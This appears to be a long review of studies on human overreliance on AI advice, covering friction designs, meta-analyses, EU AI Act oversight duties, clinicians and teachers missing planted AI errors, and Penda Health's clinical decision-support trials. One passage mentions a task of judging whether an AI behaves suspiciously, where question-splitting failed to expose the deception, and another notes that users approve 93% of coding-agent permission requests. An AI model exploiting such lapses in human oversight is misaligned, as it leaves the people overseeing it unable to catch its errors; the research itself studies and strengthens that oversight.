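Users of language models often have to judge a plan or a long draft instead of a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step in a plan for reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. After a first look at the plan, one group answered questions about its assumptions. A second group considered what would happen if a step were changed, a third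 did both, and a fourth did neither.

Questioning assumptions was the most effective at reducing overreliance, and it did not increase mental effort. Adding the "what if" exercise brought no further benefit. But participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less effective one.

The gain from questioning assumptions may be small. People who did this exercise were more likely than people with no exercise to revise their rating of whether a draft was ready to use, but the association was weak, at 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a revision could make the rating less accurate. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the groups in rotation, which should have made the groups about equal in size, but this group ended with 45 members and the group with no exercise ended with 60. If the least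 patient people gave up on the extra questions, those who stayed would have looked more careful even if the questions didn't help them.

### How less overreliance can produce more errors

Friction can reduce overreliance and still make a system's results worse. In a hypothetical example, an AI errs in 150 of 1,000 cases, and users who reject its advice are right 60% of the time. Without friction, users accept 70% of the wrong advice and reject 5% of the right advice. With friction, they accept only 50% of the wrong advice but reject 15% of the right advice, and total errors rise from 140 to 156.

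| Source of the error | Errors without friction | Errors with friction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting wrong advice | 105 | 75 |
| Rejecting wrong advice, but choosing another wrong answer | 18 | 30 |
| Rejecting right advice and choosing a wrong answer | 17 | 51 |
| Total | 140 | 156 |

With friction, users reject 30 more pieces of wrong advice and find the right answer in 18 of those cases. But they also reject 85 more pieces of right advice and get 34 of those cases wrong. Their total errors rise by 16, from fewer than the 150 the AI would make alone to more than 150. In this example, friction would have reduced errors only if users had rejected less than about 10% of the right advice.

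The result depends on how accurate both the people and the AI are. If people were right 80% of the time after rejecting advice, the same friction would prevent a net seven errors. If the AI erred in only 50 cases, and people were again right 60% of the time, friction would prevent six errors and cause 38. As models become more accurate, error reduction becomes a weaker reason to slow people down on every answer.

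Some errors are much worse than others, so counting them is not enough. If accepting a wrong answer could kill a patient and rejecting a right one only meant an unnecessary blood test, 156 errors might do less harm than 140 if fewer of them were accepted wrong answers. A designer could also add friction only for answers where the worst mistakes are likely, such as those recommending high drug doses.

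Explanations can have the opposite effect to friction, raising overreliance while reducing errors. Suppose people accepted and rejected answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured, but the model was right 85% of the time instead of half the time. Bare answers would lead to about 396 errors per 1,000 questions, and answers with explanations to about 310. With explanations, people would accept more wrong answers, but the additional right answers they accepted would outnumber them. People would probably be less suspicious of a model that was usually right, so the real gain could well be smaller. Anyone who accepted every answer would make only 150 errors.

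### Two answers, or smaller questions

Another way to discourage blind acceptance is to show more than one answer. Xu and colleagues tried this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. On a test set of 122 such questions, people working alone were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3%.

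Nearly all of the clear improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first answer and dismiss the second, even when the second was right. Two wrong answers could also distract people from reading the material carefully. The study was too small to rule out a real benefit when the model was wrong, but it suggests that people used the two answers more to draw on the model's knowledge than to catch its mistakes.

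The researchers also tested a method in which the model split each question into smaller parts, people answered the parts about which the model was unsure, and the model combined the results. This method did not show the same difference between questions the model had got right and those it had got wrong. Xu and colleagues suggest that people relied on the model less because they did not see its answers to the parts. However, in their description of the method, participants do see the model's proposed answers, so it is unclear why this method's results differed.

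Splitting a task into separate questions had very uneven results. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions, though there were few questions of each type. Splitting did not help detect deception. For example, when the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model divided it into questions about gardening. None of them covered the suspicious behaviour, so even careful answers could not reveal it.

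People were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of all the questions. This limits how many of the model's mistakes any interface could have helped these participants correct using what they already knew.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to estimate an average effect. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

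People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = -0.23, 95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07). Adding a person to a strong AI often made the results worse. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In a bird identification task with the same design, people were more accurate than the AI, at 81% to 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

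Neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly changed these averages. The researchers suggested that others focus less on such features and more on how to divide the work between people and AI. That is a reasonable lesson from the averages, but a feature that helps in some settings and hurts in others would also show little average effect.

In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI. They had AI agents find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = -0.35, interval -0.52 to -0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself.

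This time, people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation. But this finding comes from comparing different experiments, and those that included explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. The researchers did not correct for the number of features they examined, and they call these analyses exploratory. The gain is also relative to people working without AI, so it doesn't show whether an explanation helped anyone catch a mistake. Experiments that vary the explanation while keeping the AI's answer the same, such as those by Bansal and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, are better evidence on that point.

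### Would the results hold in real work?

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and paid participants a few dollars. Buçinca and colleagues paid workers $2.50 each, plus a $3 bonus for the top performer in each batch. A participant who accepts a wrong answer about carbohydrates may lose a chance at the bonus, while a dietitian who makes the same mistake could harm a patient and lose her job. The dietitian has a stronger reason to check the answer but may have little time to do it, so it is hard to know whether real stakes would make overreliance more or less common than in these experiments.

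Skill is another important difference. Most participants were members of the public working on unfamiliar problems, and in the friction example the outcome depended on how often people were right after rejecting advice. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants. Professionals may therefore gain more from the same tool, although other problems have appeared in experiments where they review AI output.

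The AI systems in these experiments also made far more mistakes than a good product would. Half the answers were wrong in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues, and three of the five plans were faulty in the one by Ghosh and colleagues. High error rates make an experiment cheaper because each participant sees several mistakes. But someone who has just caught two errors is likely to watch for a third, while someone whose AI has been right for a month may not check at all. Bansal and colleagues also told participants after every question whether they had been right, which helped some of them learn when to ignore the AI. In ordinary use, people may never find out that they accepted a mistake. A single session also can't show whether people get used to a warning and stop reading it.

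These differences make it hard to predict the size of the effects in other settings. A 16-point fall in overreliance on a food task is a poor guide to how many errors friction would prevent in a hospital or a law firm. The broader findings are more likely to hold. In several experiments with different tasks and models, explanations made wrong answers more convincing, and there is no obvious reason to expect busy people to be less persuaded by a fluent explanation. The experiments are most useful to designers as a warning that a sensible feature can fail or backfire.

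Records of ordinary chatbot use offer a partial check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from conversations that users shared publicly or agreed to release. When an answer contained something checkable and the user engaged with it, the user visibly questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with both reactions, but only slightly more with asking for evidence than with disputing the answer.

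The records also suggest that users rarely get the feature that worked best for Kim and colleagues. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Exported conversations do not always preserve links, so more answers may have included them. Biswas and Lin could not see whether users' questions exposed any mistakes, or how many users checked answers elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

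## Do human reviewers catch an AI system's mistakes?

Most participants in the experiments on explanations, confidence displays and friction were members of the public answering unfamiliar questions. Laws on human oversight instead rely on professionals who check an AI system's output in their own field and have the authority to reject it. These professionals ought to catch more mistakes, and regulators often allow risky uses of AI on the understanding that they will. But AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers.

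### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including some in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for deployers, the organisations that use it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

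According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must enable these people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration and border control.

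The clause on automation bias requires only awareness of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system. It does not specify how a provider should create this awareness, and some providers may decide that a paragraph in the manual is enough.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed above, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

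One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore still have no official standard for showing that people can oversee a system effectively.

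### Teachers who saw a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers would correct a wrong mark, and whether they treated an AI's mistakes differently from a colleague's. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10.

The suggested mark was always 5, which was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved 8, while others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the suggestion was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers also chose at random whether the teachers read that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved one, so a teacher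 who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out.

| Suggested mark | Average error, colleague's mark | Average error, AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points when the mark was too harsh (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The label had no significant effect when the mark was too lenient. They describe the increase for harsh marks as a 22% larger gap, which does not mean that teachers missed 22% of the AI's mistakes.

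Under either label, teachers who had the correct answers marked for them removed only about half of a harsh error on average, and even less of a lenient one. The error that remained mattered more than the label. Some of the remaining error may have been deliberate. In their comments, teachers mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as reasons to adjust a mark, so a teacher who gave a 4 to work worth 2 may have meant to be kind. The experiment also had no group that marked the work without a suggestion, so it cannot show how far the suggested 5 shifted teachers' marks.

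Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the marker's ability only after giving their own mark, and on average they rated the AI below a human colleague even when the suggested mark was harsh.

The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but not on those who were older, lacked such degrees or felt less confident. Megalokonomou calls this pattern "counterintuitive and concerning" in *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the study. However, the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

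### Doctors who received wrong advice

Many doctors now learn how AI systems fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did. Half of the physicians were offered sound recommendations for every case.

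 For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six.

Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were roughly 23 points lower. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

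*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* attributes the loss to automation bias. Zwaan and colleagues replied that any wrong information would mislead a doctor, whether or not it came from an AI. The trial could not rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a textbook or a human consultant.

This distinction affects the choice of remedy. If doctors defer to a chatbot because they think machines are reliable, a warning about automation bias addresses the cause. If any plausible false statement would mislead them, they need help identifying false statements. The Greek experiment partly supports Zwaan and colleagues. Teachers corrected harsh marks less fully when the marks came from an AI, but most of the remaining error was also present when they came from a colleague.

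Experience gives reviewers some protection against an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists also did much worse with wrong suggestions, dropping from 82.3% to 45.5%.

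Professionals can also trust an AI too little. In another experiment with radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts online also gave the AI too little weight, and that they made less effort when the AI was confident.

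### Warnings that tell reviewers where to look

General warnings have some effect on what reviewers notice. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who were told about AI error later said they had detected errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. But the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong, and people who say they noticed errors may not have corrected them.

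*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial of a more specific warning. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six fictional patients. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the patients contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

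Both groups had the same advice, so this was a fair test of the added signals. Unlike friction, these signals do not slow reviewers down on every answer. However, the ratings came from three other language models, so the second group also got a second opinion. That may explain why the traffic light helped but displays of a model's own uncertainty, such as the shaded words tested by Villavicencio and colleagues, did not reliably improve accuracy.

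The benefit may be smaller in practice. Other models may easily spot an error planted by researchers but miss mistakes they would make themselves, and a green light would then make those mistakes more convincing. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

Evidence from ordinary medical work is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial that compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's assistance with notes by those who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show whether they caught its mistakes.

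### Mistakes that are hard to see one at a time

Article 14 is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, so reviewers also have to prevent discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated between applicants or was designed to be fair.

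The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions were less gender-biased with the fair system, although their own biases still had an effect. In interviews afterwards, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Discrimination is hard to catch partly because it is often invisible in a single decision. A bank employee who reads one rejected application may find the reasons sensible. Someone has to compare many applications to see that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

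Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, often ask for permission before they act, so their users have to make many small decisions in quick succession. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. This figure alone does not show that anyone approved a harmful request, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were harmful. But a user who has just approved thirty harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely, and the developer cannot tell from the approval whether the user read it carefully.

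### Do oversight rules give false assurance?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is wrong.

Green also claims that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms. When an algorithm causes harm, the employee who was supposed to prevent the harm can be blamed instead of the officials who chose the algorithm or the company that built it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the decision.

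A regulator who overestimates human reviewers can allow harm even when the reviewers are useful. Suppose an AI system makes 50 serious mistakes in every 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 25 of them. The reviewers are clearly worth having. But if a regulator approved the system expecting them to catch nearly all 50, that overestimate led to harm for the people affected by the other 25.

Ezekiel Emanuel, the technology investor Vinod Khosla and two co-authors draw a very different conclusion from the limits of human reviewers. Green would keep an unreliable algorithm out of use, while they would let a reliable one work without a doctor. In an essay described by Medical Economics in August 2026, they predicted that AI could be ready to work autonomously in some areas of medicine by 2030. Trials with planted errors can't show which approach is right in a given case, because that depends on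 how often the AI is really wrong and how often reviewers overrule it when it is right.

A study of child-welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence that reviewers can help. The screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and a software tool gives them a score for the child's risk. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores that the tool should have shown.

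Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This finding deserves considerable weight because the mistakes arose in everyday work and researchers had not planted them. It does not show that the screeners caught every wrong score or that children were safer as a result.

The screeners likely succeeded in part because they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. A reviewer who sees only what the AI saw can check its reasoning but has no separate evidence that might contradict it. The experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues is consistent with this, since information about the patient that the AI lacked did improve the radiologists' performance.

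### What reviewers need

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for effective oversight, which it defines as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. Three of the conditions concern noticing a problem, and two concern acting on it. The examples of failure in this table are hypothetical.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Example of a failure |
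|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant evidence, in time | A loan officer sees single applications but no overall rejection rates |
| Information detection | To notice the evidence | A warning is lost on a crowded screen |
| Information interpretation | To understand what it means | A doctor reads a confidence score as proof |
| Oversight capability | The authority, skill and willingness to act | A junior employee is afraid to overrule the system |
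| Intervention feasibility | A workable way to act | The only option is to shut down a system that a hospital depends on |

Interaction guidelines can help most with the first three conditions, by making evidence visible and easier to understand. They can also provide a way to override an output, but they can't give reviewers authority or more time for each case. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They add that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

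Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch an AI system's mistakes. The Greek teachers had the relevant information in a simple list, knew how to mark an exercise and were free to change the grade, yet much of the error remained. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to examples in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but they did not test whether organisations that follow it have fewer accidents.

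The exercise exposed a possible weakness in the hiring example, where two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might have left it to the other. The framework also distinguishes people who check individual outputs from those who look for patterns across many. For instance, a radiologist might correct one report, while a safety officer watches for a decline in the system's accuracy over several months. Catching discrimination like that in the Joint Research Centre's experiment is a job for someone in the second role.

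### Three months of reviewing a chatbot

Short experiments show little about how oversight changes once it becomes routine. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed a chatbot that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Alongside their teaching, the tutors had to read and comment on at least five conversations each week.

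The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect. In week nine, the researchers gave them a new interface that let them filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive comments on their own reviews. The researchers also used the tutors' feedback to revise the chatbot's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

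Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most. They still doubted that their comments mattered, because the chatbot did not visibly improve after each round of reviews. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot solve this problem unless reviewers' comments lead to changes they can see.

The study measured the quality of the tutors' work experience, not the number of mistakes they caught, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. They valued the filter because it let them concentrate on the most stimulating conversations, but that could leave the dull ones unread and any mistakes in them uncaught.

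The tutors also did not agree on what the chatbot should do. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view of it in another. An interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but the people responsible for the system have to decide what counts as a mistake. Until they do, nobody can measure how many mistakes the reviewers miss.

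## What happened when these designs were tried in clinics and hospitals?

Field trials can measure whether patients get better, which short experiments can't. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with about three years of training who treats everything from coughs to heart disease, usually with no senior doctor to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that looks for mistakes in the officer's decisions during the visit, and the officer then judges whether the AI is right. This differs from most of the experiments on human oversight, in which a person looked for an AI system's mistakes.

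### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. The officer types the patient's symptoms, test results, diagnosis and treatment into an electronic record. Each time the officer finishes a section and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

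- Green means no concern and appears as a checkmark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the officer must view and acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can keep the original decision even after a red alert. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis. The tool flagged that the blood test also showed anaemia, and the officer added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis so that it could be treated.

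Korom and colleagues say the design came from officers' feedback and earlier research on clinical alerts. Its features also match several of the companies' guidelines.

| Feature of AI Consult | Matching guideline |
|---|---|
| Checks the notes when the officer leaves a section | Microsoft 3, "time services based on context" |
| Takes account of Kenyan treatment guidelines and Penda's own protocols | Microsoft 4, "show contextually relevant information" |
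| Lets the officer ignore a yellow bell | Microsoft 8, "support efficient dismissal" |
| Gives a reason with each colour | Microsoft 11, "make clear why the system did what it did" |
| Stops the officer at a red alert | IBM's advice to add friction at important decisions |

The tool follows Microsoft's Guideline 2, which calls for telling users how well a system works, less closely. The colour indicates how serious a problem might be, but not how often such alerts are wrong. Penda's staff instead explained the tool's limitations to officers in person.

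Much of the design came from failed attempts. In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to request advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. An early version of the new interface showed nothing when the notes were fine, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green checkmark to show that they could continue.

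### Fewer errors, as judged from the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

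Korom and colleagues treated the first month as a trial run and based their main results on visits from 1 March onwards.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the study's figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to just under 50%. That is a large gain for a tool that costs a few cents per patient, but many errors remained.

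One weakness of the error ratings is that the physicians judged the notes without seeing the patients, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If an officer asked about allergies but didn't write down the answer, that would look like a mistake, and a reminder to write it down would seem to have prevented one. This probably matters most for history-taking, where rated errors fell the most. The physicians also agreed only moderately on which visits contained errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

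The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), and the difference was greatest in visits where the tool ran many checks.

In Penda's routine follow-up calls, about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients went elsewhere for treatment was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. They were less likely to do so if the physicians had judged their medicines inappropriate (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because some patients wanted drugs they did not need.

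### The same colours worked better after coaching

The tool achieved much less in its first month. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the notes was still red when the tool last checked it. At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% both for officers who could see the red alerts and for those who could not, so the officers who saw alerts were resolving hardly more of the problems.

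Penda changed both the tool and its rollout. Shadowing officers at work showed that alerts often arrived too late, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. They also stopped the tool from asking for information that Penda doesn't routinely collect, such as a child's blood pressure. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached officers on using the tool, and managers told each officer how their left-in-red rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

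The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month (95% confidence interval -3.0% to 11.1%) to 12.7% afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so part of the increase may be chance. But together with the left-in-red rate, these figures suggest that a mandatory pop-up does little if the people who see it have no reason to take it seriously. The figures don't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster, better-targeted alerts. Red alerts also did not always appear reliably early in the first month, so that month was not a fair test of the interface.

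In those early weeks, an infant came in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool had logged several red alerts about the heart and lungs without showing them to the clinician. The model had identified the danger in both cases, but nobody can know whether acting on its advice would have saved either patient.

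Officers with the tool also seem to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which any section's first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. They may have become better clinicians, or better at writing notes that pass the model's checks. Physicians who graded the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while an OpenAI model found 22% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the higher figure may reflect officers writing for an AI reader.

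### A trial that followed patients for two weeks

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. They ran a cluster-randomised trial at all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

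The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Failure was very slightly more common with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 suggests that the tool helped.

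The conflict most likely arose because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the tool group and 13% of the other. Some clinics may see sicker patients or have worse results for other reasons, and a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures whatever the officers do. The adjusted analysis accounts for the clinic and the officer, so its comparison is fairer.

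An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at a high-risk clinic | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at a low-risk clinic | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Failures at both | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures at each clinic, but the total is higher with the tool because three quarters of the patients treated with it attend the high-risk clinic. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues do not report the number of failures at each clinic, so nobody outside the trial can confirm that this happened. Differences between officers may also have contributed. A few busy officers with many failures would strongly affect the raw percentages, and the adjusted analysis would partly correct for that.

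The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is very uncertain, with an interval from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted reduction in the odds, and the actual number of failures was higher with the tool. The adjusted estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

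Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is true in absolute terms, since their estimate ranges from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. But only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure to begin with, so preventing 13 would be a large improvement. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, and detecting a smaller benefit would have required more than 100,000 patients.

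### Better notes, but no clear gain for patients

The notes did improve. Expert reviewers read 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool (95% confidence interval 28% to 136%). They also rated the treatment plans and the completeness of the notes higher.

More specific measures of care differed little between the groups. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever in the tool group and 79% in the other group. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed in the tool group and 5.5% in the other. The trial found no clear difference in malaria prescriptions or in the care of malnourished children, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Fourteen people in the tool group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital, far too few to tell whether the tool prevents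 serious harm.

At least two things could explain why better notes did not lead to measurably healthier patients. The improvement may partly have been in the writing. The interface made it easy for officers to copy GPT-4o's suggestions into the record, so reviewers who praised a treatment plan may sometimes have been praising the model's wording. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many of the conditions seen in primary care get better by themselves, so even much better decisions would change few outcomes. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

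### Good advice that officers did not follow

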